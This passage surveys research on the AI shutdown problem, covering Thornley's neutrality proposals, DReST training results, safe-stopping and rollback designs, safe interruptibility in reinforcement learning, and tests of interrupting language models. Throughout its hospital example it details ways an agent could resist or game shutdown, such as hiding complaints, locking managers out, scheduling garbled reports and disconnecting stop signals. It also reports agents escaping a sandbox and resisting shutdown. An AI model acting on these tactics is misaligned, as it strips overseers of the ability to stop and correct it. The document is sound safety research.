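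Thornley acknowledges this recklessness and gives an example of his own, Work or Steal. An agent can earn $1 for its user legally or steal $2. If people don't stop it, it then earns another $100. They stop it 1 per cent of the time if it works and 99 per cent of the time if it steals. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but a neutral agent steals because stealing pays $1 more whether or not people stop it.

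Thorstad points out that such losses have no upper limit. In his example, an agent collects coins on a small grid for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary learning agent presses the button to reach more coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it only some of the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad calls this a high safety tax and questions whether it is worth accepting. In the grid, each choice fixes how long the agent runs, which Thornley expects to happen only in training. But the objection also holds when the length is uncertain, because raising the later earnings in Work or Steal from $100 to $1 million wouldn't stop the agent from stealing.

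Thornley replies that any agent whose goals are not fully aligned with people's will sometimes choose badly, that this one at least lets people stop it, and that they can then retrain it to take into account whatever they objected to. If training lowers the payoff from stealing at the first step from 2 to 0, the agent works instead of stealing. Similarly, a penalty of 2 for moving records unannounced would lower the night shift's score to 74, and the hospital's agent would go back to plain Staged.

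These replies are reasonable when people can recover from a mistake. After the night shift, for example, the old records are still readable and the managers can start again. But retraining happens after the damage is done, and it covers only the shortcuts that people have noticed. The agent still gives no weight to keeping its users' trust, except where trainers have assigned value to the behaviour that earns it.

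#### What counts as a stop

A neutral agent protects itself from accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so a robot hit by a car hasn't shut down in this sense. In his example, a robot can cross a busy road, with an even chance of earning 4 or nothing, or wait and earn 3 for certain. The shutdown signal comes at the same time either way, so the robot compares the expected earnings, 2 for crossing and 3 for waiting, and waits.

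Under this definition, if the hospital's managers cut the power without sending the signal, the agent counts the cut as an accident. Suppose it expects a 5 per cent chance of such a power cut when no order comes, and a power cut does as much damage as a stop. Staged then scores 71. Changing the code on the server-room door raises the score to 72, even after a deduction of 3 for making the change, so the agent locks the managers out. To avoid this, the designer would have to make every legitimate way of stopping the agent count as the signal.

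### When resisting costs nothing

The fourth step of Thornley's argument, that resisting shutdown always has a downside for the agent, has exceptions. For example, an agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the best site. Thornley recommends having several separate ways to stop the agent, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

Another exception is that POST doesn't prevent an agent from building helpers that resist shutdown, if those helpers are useful at every trajectory length. Thornley expects the agent to copy itself instead, since a copy is easy to make and would also be neutral, while a capable helper with different preferences would have to be trained separately.

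#### Evidence of power

An agent may also treat its survival as evidence that it is more capable. Thornley alters the paperclip example so that an agent that resists and keeps running expects to make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. Resisting is now worse if people stop the agent after one step (0 paperclips against 1) but better if they stop it after two (10 against 3). Neutrality no longer determines the choice, and with equal weights Neutrality+ favours resisting, by 10 to 4.

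Thornley argues that this will rarely matter:

- Keeping running *without* resisting is also good news, because it suggests that people approve of the work.
- Surviving after a feeble attempt is even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a determined one, so the agent will prefer feeble attempts. In his example, the attempt the agent prefers raises its chance of continuing only from 10 to 10.01 per cent.
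- The effect shrinks as the agent learns how powerful it is.
- People can make resistance more expensive.

The second reply is ingenious, but it works only if resistance that takes little effort is ineffective. Hiding complaints in an unread folder takes little effort and works well. With a press weight of 0.2, the hospital's agent would use Block if the resulting good news added more than 3.75 to the value it expected from finishing. The third reply is stronger here, because an agent that has moved records for several hospitals would learn little about its own abilities from one more transfer.

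#### Build Robot

Because the agent conditions on when it stops, it can still manage the news. Thornley adapts the coin example from Soares and colleagues. The agent earns $1 at each of its first two steps. If the coin lands heads, it runs for a third step and earns nothing more. If the coin lands tails, people will probably stop it after two steps, but it earns another $3 if they don't. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown on tails.

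| Outcome | Total earned | Chance without the robot | Chance with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, three steps | $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, two steps | $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tails, three steps | $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent is stopped after two steps, it earns $2 with or without the robot. If it is stopped after three, it expects to earn $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it. If the robot costs nothing, the agent builds it.

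Thornley's main reply is that the agent has to bind itself in advance. Once it has seen tails, it won't resist, because resisting only makes it worse off at each length. The agent also won't build the robot if doing so costs $1, and in this example any cost above about 42 cents is enough to deter it.

In the hospital, the loss from sending the garbled progress report is a weaker deterrent. Suppose finishing Staged is worth 115 if the new system is fast and 75 if it is slow, with equal chances. The agent can schedule the report to go out only if the system is slow. That raises its score from 75 to about 90, although the plan is actually worth about 42. Sending the report would have to cause a loss of about 89, instead of 3, to deter the agent, because it gives little weight to the cases in which the report goes out.

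A better safeguard is that the agent has to bind itself. If it can cancel the scheduled report, it will do so once it learns that the system is slow, to save the 3. The hospital could therefore require every scheduled message to be cancellable. But this safeguard is hard to reconcile with Thornley's answer to the worry about gaps filling in. That answer relies on an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it, and an agent good at that might not need a robot to bind it.

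Thornley adds that a neutral agent won't pay to hide what it is doing. Given a choice between a secret robot for $1 and an obvious one for 50 cents, it builds the obvious one, even if that makes an immediate shutdown almost certain. He also expects that the commitment the agent is most likely to make is harmless, namely to shut itself down unless it gets the best news. For the hospital, that would mean a series of abandoned transfers, and a garbled report waiting in an outbox is easy to overlook even if nobody has hidden it.

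### Training by discounting repeats

Compensation and the die both start from a utility function that somebody has to get into the agent. For POST there is a training method. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same short task many times, without being able to remember earlier rounds, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

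λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in eight of the first ten rounds. In the eleventh round, its reward is multiplied by 0.9³, or about 0.73, if it chooses the long run, and by 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37, if it chooses the short one. Since the agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises the total reward does this.

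They tested it on simple agents in a small grid. A round lasts four steps, or eight if the agent walks over a button that delays shutdown. The short run leaves time to collect a coin worth 2, and the long run one worth 3. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 rounds each, and measured two things:

- *Neutrality score*: how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the lengths, measured as entropy in bits. With two lengths, always choosing the same one scores 0 and an even split scores 1.
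- *Usefulness score*: the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents nearly always delayed shutdown, while the DReST agents did so about half the time. Both groups learned to collect coins at about the same speed. The usefulness score can't reveal the loss that worries Thorstad, because it compares each run only with other runs of the same length.

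People training a real agent may not know m, the most the agent could achieve at each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore left m out and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the agent still chose its less common length at least 11 per cent of the time. This suggests that a rough estimate of m would probably be enough.

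### Larger agents and language models

In the first experiment, each agent was trained and tested in the same grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 new ones. In the new grids, the DReST agents scored about 0.75 on both neutrality and usefulness. They were 11 per cent (PPO) and 18 per cent (A2C) more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

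In June 2026 the same team, posting on LessWrong as Thornley, carissacullen and colleagues, reported new experiments with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models on 2,048 written problems. Each problem offered two short options and two long ones, with one good and one bad option of each length. On new kinds of task, Qwen's probability of choosing a long option fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost never chose a bad option.

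A second test resembled the shutdown problem more closely. In 500 new problems, the model had an option that made a longer run more likely. Like Resist in the paperclip example, this option raised the model's expected score but lowered its score at every length, so a neutral agent would never choose it.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before training | After training | Share of problems where paying was the likeliest choice, before | After |
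|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 1% |
| Llama | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

The models had trained only on choices where the lengths were certain, so these results support Thornley's claim that a lack of preference between certain lengths carries over to uncertain ones. But if Qwen picked its answers according to these probabilities, it would still pay to influence the shutdown almost a third of the time. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a smaller Llama model and a human overseer it could influence, training reduced the rate from 91 to 47 per cent.

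Three control tests suggest that the two models had learned somewhat different things. Qwen favoured influencing the shutdown when that improved its score at every length, was nearly indifferent when it left those scores unchanged, and leaned against it when it lowered them, which is roughly what neutrality predicts. Llama avoided influencing the shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. People might welcome that caution, but it isn't the preference that Thornley's theorems describe.

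None of these tests asked a model to accept a worse result if it finishes a task in exchange for a better result if it is stopped, so they provide evidence about whether a model tries to influence shutdown but not about whether it prepares for it. They also used short written choices. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts stop requests into recorded programming sessions, which would be a more realistic test for a DReST agent. So far it has tested seven current models, none of them trained with DReST.

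## Requiring that the agent can be stopped safely at every step

A designer can also leave the chance of a press out of the agent's scoring, so the agent needs no press weight. The designer instead allows only plans in which every step is a *safe stopping point*, a moment when people can stop the agent without serious damage.

Yudkowsky calls such plans *abortable*. In the car-painting example, an AI with an abortable plan works out the abort when it plans the painting, and builds its nanomachines so that a single instruction makes all of them, including their copies, quietly destroy themselves. The half-finished job and the abort should together change the world as little as possible, and the AI should have almost nothing left to do once the instruction comes.

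For the hospital, a better abort routine would leave wards that had already changed over on the new system and return the others to the old one. Deleting every record the agent had moved would leave few traces, but the wards that had changed over would lose a working system. The agent would write and test the abort routine before moving the first ward.

### How a self-driving car keeps a stop in reserve

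Engineers have built planners for cars that always keep a safe way out. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a checking program that works alongside a car's ordinary motion planner:

1. The planner proposes a motion that avoids a collision if other road users do what they are most likely to do.
2. The checker works out everywhere the other road users could legally go. It finds the last moment on the proposed route at which the car could still avoid all of them, and accepts the route only up to that moment.
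3. From there, it adds a *fail-safe trajectory* that ends in a safe state, such as standing still where stopping is allowed.
4. The car drives the new stretch only if the checker has found both parts.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains by induction why a car that starts out safe stays safe. At each planning step, the car has a fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous step. If the planner finds a new stretch followed by another fail-safe manoeuvre, the car takes that stretch. Otherwise, it carries out the manoeuvre it already has. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) applies the same idea to the car's software by requiring every component that proposes a trajectory to supply a fail-safe one with it.

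The check does not depend on how likely the danger is. If a driver could legally swerve, the car must be able to avoid the swerve, even if only one driver in a million would do it. A hospital using this approach would assume the agent could be stopped at any moment, so the agent could not relax the check by making stops rarer.

The requirement need not make the car drive worse. TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* quotes Althoff saying that the safety module caused no loss of driving performance in simulations based on real traffic. But the designer has to decide how abrupt a stop may be. Gentle braking needs more room, so the planner more often fails to find a safe stretch and has to stop the car. The 2018 work used a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, which stops a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour in about 24 metres; braking twice as hard would halve that distance.

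### Undoing what a software agent has done

Software engineers have a similar tool, the database *transaction*, which is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If a transaction fails halfway, the database returns to its earlier state. A transfer that lasts several days is too long for one transaction, so engineers use a *saga*, a method that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that a saga divides a long job into short transactions and pairs each with a compensating transaction that reverses its effect. To abandon the job, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order.

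Researchers have adapted this to agents built on language models. *POLAR* (2026) compares two such systems. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the workflow, so it designs the abort together with the plan, much as Yudkowsky proposed. STRATUS records the actions it has carried out, and a separate "undo agent" reverses them, starting with the most recent. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect the undo steps only after the agent has acted. In the hospital, the managers would want to see those steps before the transfer began.

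The other common method is *rollback*, which means saving a copy of the current state, called a *checkpoint*, and returning to it later. A checkpoint has to include more than the agent's conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting the latest turns from a chat doesn't reverse a change to a file or a request sent to another system. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context and its working environment together. It also keeps a record of the failed attempt so the agent can try something else.

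#### Effects outside the system

A checkpoint covers only what the system controls. *ACRFence* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent creates a reference number and completes the transfer. Bob, who runs the service that confirms receipts, makes it return a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The operator restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a second transfer, and Bob receives another $500.

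Few systems can reverse effects of this kind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that only correct the agent's own stored facts or reverse part of a task, so systems that can reverse a payment or a deletion are rarer still. Planarian, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews, saves local files and records a compensating action for each change it makes elsewhere. It can reverse those other changes only if the compensating actions exist and work when needed.

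In the hospital, the agent can discard its copies of a ward's records while the originals still exist. If it has sent a prescription to the pharmacy, it can send a cancellation, but this works only if somebody reads it before the patient takes the medicine. If a nurse has already given a dose because an allergy was missing from the record, the agent cannot undo it.

The *Five-Plane* architecture sorts actions in advance by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for those it cannot. Another safeguard is to delay an action's effect. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which buffering external actions until they passed a check reduced irreversible mistakes. The hospital's agent could hold prescriptions until staff had checked the ward's allergy records, so stopping it before then would leave no prescriptions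 to cancel.

Rollback can also do damage. Suppose a nurse enters a newly discovered allergy in the new system on Tuesday, and the managers stop the transfer on Wednesday. Restoring Monday's copy would erase that entry. *ACRFence* lists complaints from users of the coding tool Cursor that undoing one agent's work also undid the work of unrelated agents. The hospital's abort routine would have to copy new entries back to the old system before anyone relied on the old system again.

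### A minimum value for every stop

These methods suggest a simple rule for the hospital's agent. It discards every plan that would leave the hospital below −10 if somebody stopped it, then chooses the remaining plan that would have the highest value if it were finished. This combination is an illustration, and neither Yudkowsky nor the car engineers has proposed it as a solution to the shutdown problem.

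| Plan | Value if finished | Value if stopped | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 100 | −60 | No |
| Quick with Block | 97 | −63 | No |
| Staged | 95 | −5 | Yes |
| Staged with Block | 92 | −8 | Yes |
| Small batches | 60 | 10 | Yes |

The agent chooses Staged and leaves the complaints alone, because Block lowers the finished value by 3 and gets no credit for making a press less likely. The minimum works like caution in Carey and Everitt's definition, with the neutral level set at −10. Holtman's penalty for falling below a minimum led to the same choice, but unlike this rule, it could be outweighed by a large enough gain.

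The rule's drawback is that the agent chooses Staged no matter how likely a press is. As with a press weight of 0.2, the hospital loses 4.4 in expectation if the chance of a press is 0.01, and 10 if it is 0.9.

The minimum may be easier to choose than a press weight, which depends on a guess at how likely a stop is. The minimum depends on how much disruption the wards could cope with, and the managers probably know more about that.

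The rule limits the damage from a stop, but not how much the hospital gives up to avoid that damage. The agent would choose Staged over a plan worth 1,000 if finished and −11 if stopped, even if a press were almost impossible. The agent also ignores differences in the value if stopped once plans meet the minimum. It would reject Staged for a plan worth 95.1 if finished and −10 if stopped, however likely a press was.

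#### Checking every step

The minimum has to apply to each possible stopping time separately. Suppose another plan is worth 97 if finished and 0 if the managers stop it on any day from Monday to Thursday. On Friday it moves all the remaining records at once, and a stop then would be worth −30. The average value of a stop over the five days is −6, which is above the minimum, but the value of a stop on Friday is well below it.

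An average would also bring back the agent's reason to influence shutdown. To calculate one, the agent would need to know how likely a stop is on each day, and it could make a bad plan acceptable by steering the managers towards stopping it on a harmless day. Checking each day separately prevents this.

The designer also has to define "value if finished" carefully, or the agent can raise it merely by changing what an unpressed button indicates. If the definition conditions on nobody pressing the button, scheduling the garbled report for a slow system would raise Staged's finished value from 95 to about 114.5. If the definition instead supposes that nothing makes the managers want a stop, the report lowers the value to 93.5, and the agent has no reason to schedule it or to change the server-room door code.

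#### Influence that the rule allows

The agent still interferes when interfering helps with the task. For example, it would run the unannounced night shift, because the shift adds to Staged's finished value and stays above the minimum.

The agent also doesn't respond to the managers' Monday message, because the message changes neither column of the table. The managers could respond themselves by raising the minimum to zero, and the agent would switch to Small batches. But this change would reduce the value of the agent's best plan from 95 to 60, so an agent that foresaw it would have a reason to prevent it.

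### Saying what counts as a safe stop

Even for cars, it is hard to define which states are safe. Pek and Althoff note in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that lawmakers consider this an open problem that urgently needs a solution. They call a state safe if the car can move from it to another safe state without a collision. This definition is circular unless some state counts as safe without any further movement, so they start with a car standing still behind a stopped vehicle, in an area where the traffic rules allow it to stop. They then work backwards to the states from which the car can reach that position, and the states from which it can reach those.

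Stopping is not always safe, as the 2018 work on fail-safe driving acknowledges. For example, a car that stops in the middle of a junction could cause an accident.

A building site has no obvious equivalent of the parked car. A wall not yet tied to the frame might stand only while props hold it. The agent could plan around this by never raising more wall than it could prop within an hour, but props loosen and rain gets into an open building, so the stopped site may be safe for a month but dangerous after a year.

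The records transfer has a similar time limit. A stop under Staged leaves the hospital at −5 only while the old system works. If its licence runs out in June and nobody has restarted the transfer by then, the wards will lose any records not yet transferred. A designer therefore has to say how long the stopped state should last and who will look after it.

Detailed shutdown instructions have their own risks. Soares and colleagues suspect that any shutdown rule requiring an agent to dispose of dangerous materials could lead it to follow the wording in a harmful way. For instance, an agent told to leave no solvents on the building site might pour them down a drain.

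### What a halt reaches

A company can stop a model quickly and still leave the model's work running. In September 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that an agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping the models that its researchers run. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

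The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how this works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it.

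Refusing the next request stops the model from choosing another step, but the hospital agent's midnight deletion job would still run. A deletion already in progress could also continue, because the database can finish it without the model.

OpenAI limits this problem in training by restricting what a job can affect. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the company trains its models without an internet connection and stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online. A hospital cannot contain its agent in the same way, because the agent needs access to live records. OpenAI's public products also run on a different system from Control Room and have their own way of taking a model out of service.

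Halting the model's output also prevents the agent from carrying out its own abort, because it can no longer reason its way back to a safe state. The hospital therefore needs an abort routine that ordinary software can run without the model, such as a list of compensating actions prepared in advance. The fail-safe designs for cars have a comparable weakness, because Pek and Althoff assume redundant hardware that lets the car still steer and brake when something breaks.

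If Control Room breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. This helps defend against an agent that wants to keep running, because disabling Control Room would stop the agent too. But an outage can also halt a job at a moment nobody chose, so a transfer that managers can stop safely only at a convenient time would fail this test.

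### A rule that rewards making stops impossible

The agent ranks plans by their finished value, so it gains 5 from any loophole that lets Quick meet the minimum. Suppose the rule is "Whenever the managers stop the transfer, the hospital must be at −10 or better." An agent that disconnected the stop signal would satisfy this rule, because no stop would occur. If disconnecting the signal lowered the finished value by 3, Quick would still be worth 97, and the agent would choose it over Staged.

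A rule about probability has the same fault. Suppose the rule allows at most a 1 per cent chance of a stop that leaves the hospital below −10. At a press probability of 0.2, Quick breaks this rule, but adding Block cuts the chance to exactly 1 per cent. Quick with Block then passes and beats Staged by 97 to 95, so the agent hides the complaints because of the safety rule.

To close these loopholes, the agent must work out what would happen under do(press) at every step, even at steps where it believes nobody can stop it. Quick is then worth −60 and Quick with Block is worth −63, however likely a press is.

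The rule also needs a deadline. Otherwise, an agent on Quick could plan to respond to a stop on Tuesday by finishing the transfer on Thursday and then shutting down. Its "stopped" value would be close to 100, and Quick would pass. If the agent has to reach an acceptable state within an hour, that plan fails. The same deadline would rule out demolishing a half-built house as a way of stopping.

Even with a deadline, having the agent plan as if a shutdown order will get through does not ensure that a real one will. If disconnecting the signal freed some storage and raised Staged's finished value to 96, the agent would disconnect it. The designer therefore has to separately require that a real order can reach the agent and end its work at every step. The agent could hide complaints and still meet that requirement, because the signal would work if the managers knew they had a reason to use it.

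Soares and colleagues distrust patching an agent's incentives in this way. They argue that if designers penalise deception, the agent still has a reason to look for ways of misleading people that their definition of deception misses. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerator to compete with the heating, instead of redesigning the heating. The same criticism applies to the minimum value, since an agent that would do better with Quick has a reason to search for gaps in the rule. But the state of the records is easier to define than deception, and staff can check part of it by opening the old system and looking up a patient's allergies.

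## Checking a trained agent for both faults

Most of the designs so far are formulas for what an agent should value. A trained agent learns its habits from its training runs, which can lead it to fail to prepare for a stop or to interfere with one. Suppose the hospital trains its agent on simulated transfers. If nobody ever stops one, Quick scores best and the agent never learns the consequences of leaving a transfer half-finished. If managers stop some transfers and those runs score badly, the agent can learn to prepare. But hiding complaints also raises its score, so the same training rewards Block.

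Leaving the stopped runs out of the training data doesn't help, because the agent then learns only from transfers that finished. This favours Quick, and the agent can raise its average by getting the slow transfers stopped.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot earns nothing for those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

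Their solution was to have the interruption override the robot's actions for a while, and to use a learning rule that takes no account of the override. They compared two standard rules. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a new figure:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q available in the next situation)
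- Sarsa: r + γ · (the Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is the weight on later rewards. If a person overrides the next action, Sarsa uses the value of the imposed action, so its estimate for going outside falls. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available, whether or not the agent gets to take it, so its estimate stays the same.

In a small example from the proof, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 at every step on a route where people may impose an action that earns nothing. With γ at 0.5 and no interruptions, the two choices are worth 1.8 and 2. If at least half of the interruptions take effect, the interruptible route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it, while Q-learning still takes the interruptible route. Orseau and Armstrong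 also prove that Sarsa becomes safe if it updates its estimates using the action it would have chosen instead of the imposed one.

The proofs require some button presses to have no effect during training, because an agent that people interrupt every time it reaches some situation may never learn what happens after it. The share of presses that work can still rise towards 100 per cent.

An agent that learns in this way acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. It therefore has no reason to influence the button press, but also no reason to prepare for it, so in the hospital it would choose Quick. Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that knows it will be interrupted at two every morning to arrange its work so that the interruption does little harm, and wrote that this "may require a completely different solution".

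### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a test. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. It has to pass a square where, half the time, an interruption stops it until the episode ends. It can take a longer path over a button that disables the interruption.

The direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reused the grid with language-model agents. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so the direct route earns either 42 or −100, averaging −29, while the detour always earns 38.

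Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents. A2C, which learns from the actions it takes, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, but only after a small code change made it learn from the action the interruption had imposed instead of the one Rainbow had proposed. An implementation detail can therefore determine whether an agent interferes.

In another of their grids, the agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to some gold. Drinking it earns a reward of 5, but afterwards 90 per cent of the agent's moves are random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. An agent trained with Rainbow drank the whisky, but one trained with a version of Rainbow that used a Sarsa-style rule walked around the flask.

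The two grids test related abilities. In both, something will override the agent's later choices, and the agent either plans for that or doesn't. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained four learning rules on both, using a smaller whisky grid:

| Learning rule | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
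| Sarsa, counting the action it would have chosen | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, counting the action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies vary the whole policy at random and keep whatever earns more reward. The rules that adapted their plans to an override were exactly the ones that learned to avoid it. Whether a rule learns about the policy it is following does not explain this difference, though Leike and colleagues had suspected it did. The version of Sarsa in the second row learns about the policy it is following and still ignores overrides.

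Langlois and Everitt found one way to get the right behavior in both grids. The designer can have Q-learning record the drunken stumbling as part of how the world works, so that the agent learns to avoid the whisky, and record the off switch as an override, so that the agent ignores the switch. This works because the whisky and the switch are separate. In the hospital, though, the agent should prepare for the managers' stop and also not influence it. If the designer records the stop as part of the world, the agent learns both Staged and Block. If the designer records it as an override, the agent learns neither.

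Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which include A2C. Leike and colleagues note that these methods are not safely interruptible without modification, although a simple change can sometimes make them so. A language model would learn to interfere with interruptions only if somebody interrupted some of its training runs, the interruptions lowered its reward, and it could influence whether they happened.

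### Interrupting language models

Researchers have since interrupted language models in the middle of their work. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, gave mathematics and programming problems to open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They let each model finish once, then cut its reasoning off at points from 10 to 90 per cent of the full length and did one of three things:

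- *Hard interrupt*: they closed the reasoning and made the model answer at once.
- *Soft interrupt*: they told it to answer faster.
- *Update*: they changed the problem, for example by correcting a number.

After a hard interrupt, answers were generally better the later the interrupt came. But on hard problems, early interrupts produced answers up to ten times as long as usual, because the models went on reasoning inside the answer, sometimes in code comments. Some models stopped reasoning almost immediately when told to hurry, which lowered accuracy by up to 30 per cent. Late updates lowered accuracy by up to 60 per cent, often because the model doubted that the correction was genuine. Adding a note that confirmed the user had sent the correction removed this loss on the easier problems.

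The hard interrupt comes close to measuring what a stop leaves behind, because it scores the answer a model can give when interrupted. But nobody told the models that they might be interrupted, so they had no reason to work in an order that would leave a good partial answer. The experiment also had no environment that a stop could damage.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested interruptions on websites, where clicks and typing have lasting effects. They ran six models on 165 tasks, such as finding a route or managing a shop, and 60 per cent of the way through sent a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 per cent of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 about 23 per cent. Most of the successes came within ten actions. All six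 models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

One failure resembles the hospital's problem. An agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user named a different starting point. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old address in the form, then reported times for the wrong journey. An agent winding down a transfer must likewise change the records themselves, not just its account of them. But in these tasks the agent always carried on after the message, and Zou and colleagues scored whether it finished the revised task, not what it would have left behind if the user had told it to stop.

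*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) uses a real halt. It arrives after an agent checking a server's condition has run its first or second command. The experimenters record how many more commands the agent runs, if any, and whether its last message mentions the halt. The commands typically only read information, such as free disk space, so stopping between them leaves nothing half done.

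In other tests, such as Schlatter's, some leading models resisted shutdown. Together, these experiments measure obedience, interference and recovery, but none measures whether an agent arranges its work in advance so that a shutdown would do little harm.

### Working against a limit

Language models sometimes change how they work when they estimate that they are near the limit of their context window, the amount of text they can process at once. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its progress and close out tasks as it approached this limit. The summaries are a kind of preparation, since someone else could use them to continue the work. But the model also took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete, even when it had plenty of room left.

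*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured this "context anxiety" with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves disks between pegs. Every problem fitted within the models' limits, but 73 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures came from giving up because it supposedly lacked room, compared with 11 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In runs that showed the anxiety, models overestimated how much text they needed by about 24 per cent. Training on solutions without the anxiety reduced it by more than half.

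These models expected an interruption that wasn't coming. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite mistake. At each turn of a recorded task, the researchers asked the model how much more of its budget it would need, or whether it could no longer finish. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they would need more often than they overestimated it. On tasks that eventually failed, they mostly still expected to succeed after 60 per cent of the budget had gone, and recognised the failure only in the last fifth, which leaves an agent little time to prepare for the end.

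The wording of a warning also matters. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents coped well with a limit on the number of turns but badly with a time limit stated once at the start. A vague reminder at every turn to act with urgency worked better than a countdown in seconds. An agent that is told only once that a stop is likely might therefore fail to prepare because it has lost track of the warning, rather than because it lacks a reason to prepare.

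Unlike with a press, the models could not change the context limit, so their behaviour shows that they can respond to an expected stop but not whether they would try to prevent one.

### A two-sided test

A test for both faults must give the agent a reason to prepare and an opportunity to interfere. The test below is an illustration based on the hospital's transfer, not a published benchmark.

1. The tester builds a simulated hospital with invented patients and gives the agent the three plans.
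2. At every step, the agent sees the chance that somebody will stop the transfer, which is 0.01, 0.2 or 0.9.
3. In half of the runs, a random number settles in advance whether and when the stop comes, and the agent knows that nothing it does can change this. In the other half, the managers decide. The agent can then use Block to cut the chance to 0.01, or send a garbled report to raise it to 0.99.
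4. At a random step in every run, the tester copies the whole simulation and halts the copy. The original runs on and stops only as often as the agent has been told.
5. An hour after the halt, the tester scores the copy by looking up patients in both systems. In the original, the tester scores the time, messages and task value that the agent has spent on the button.

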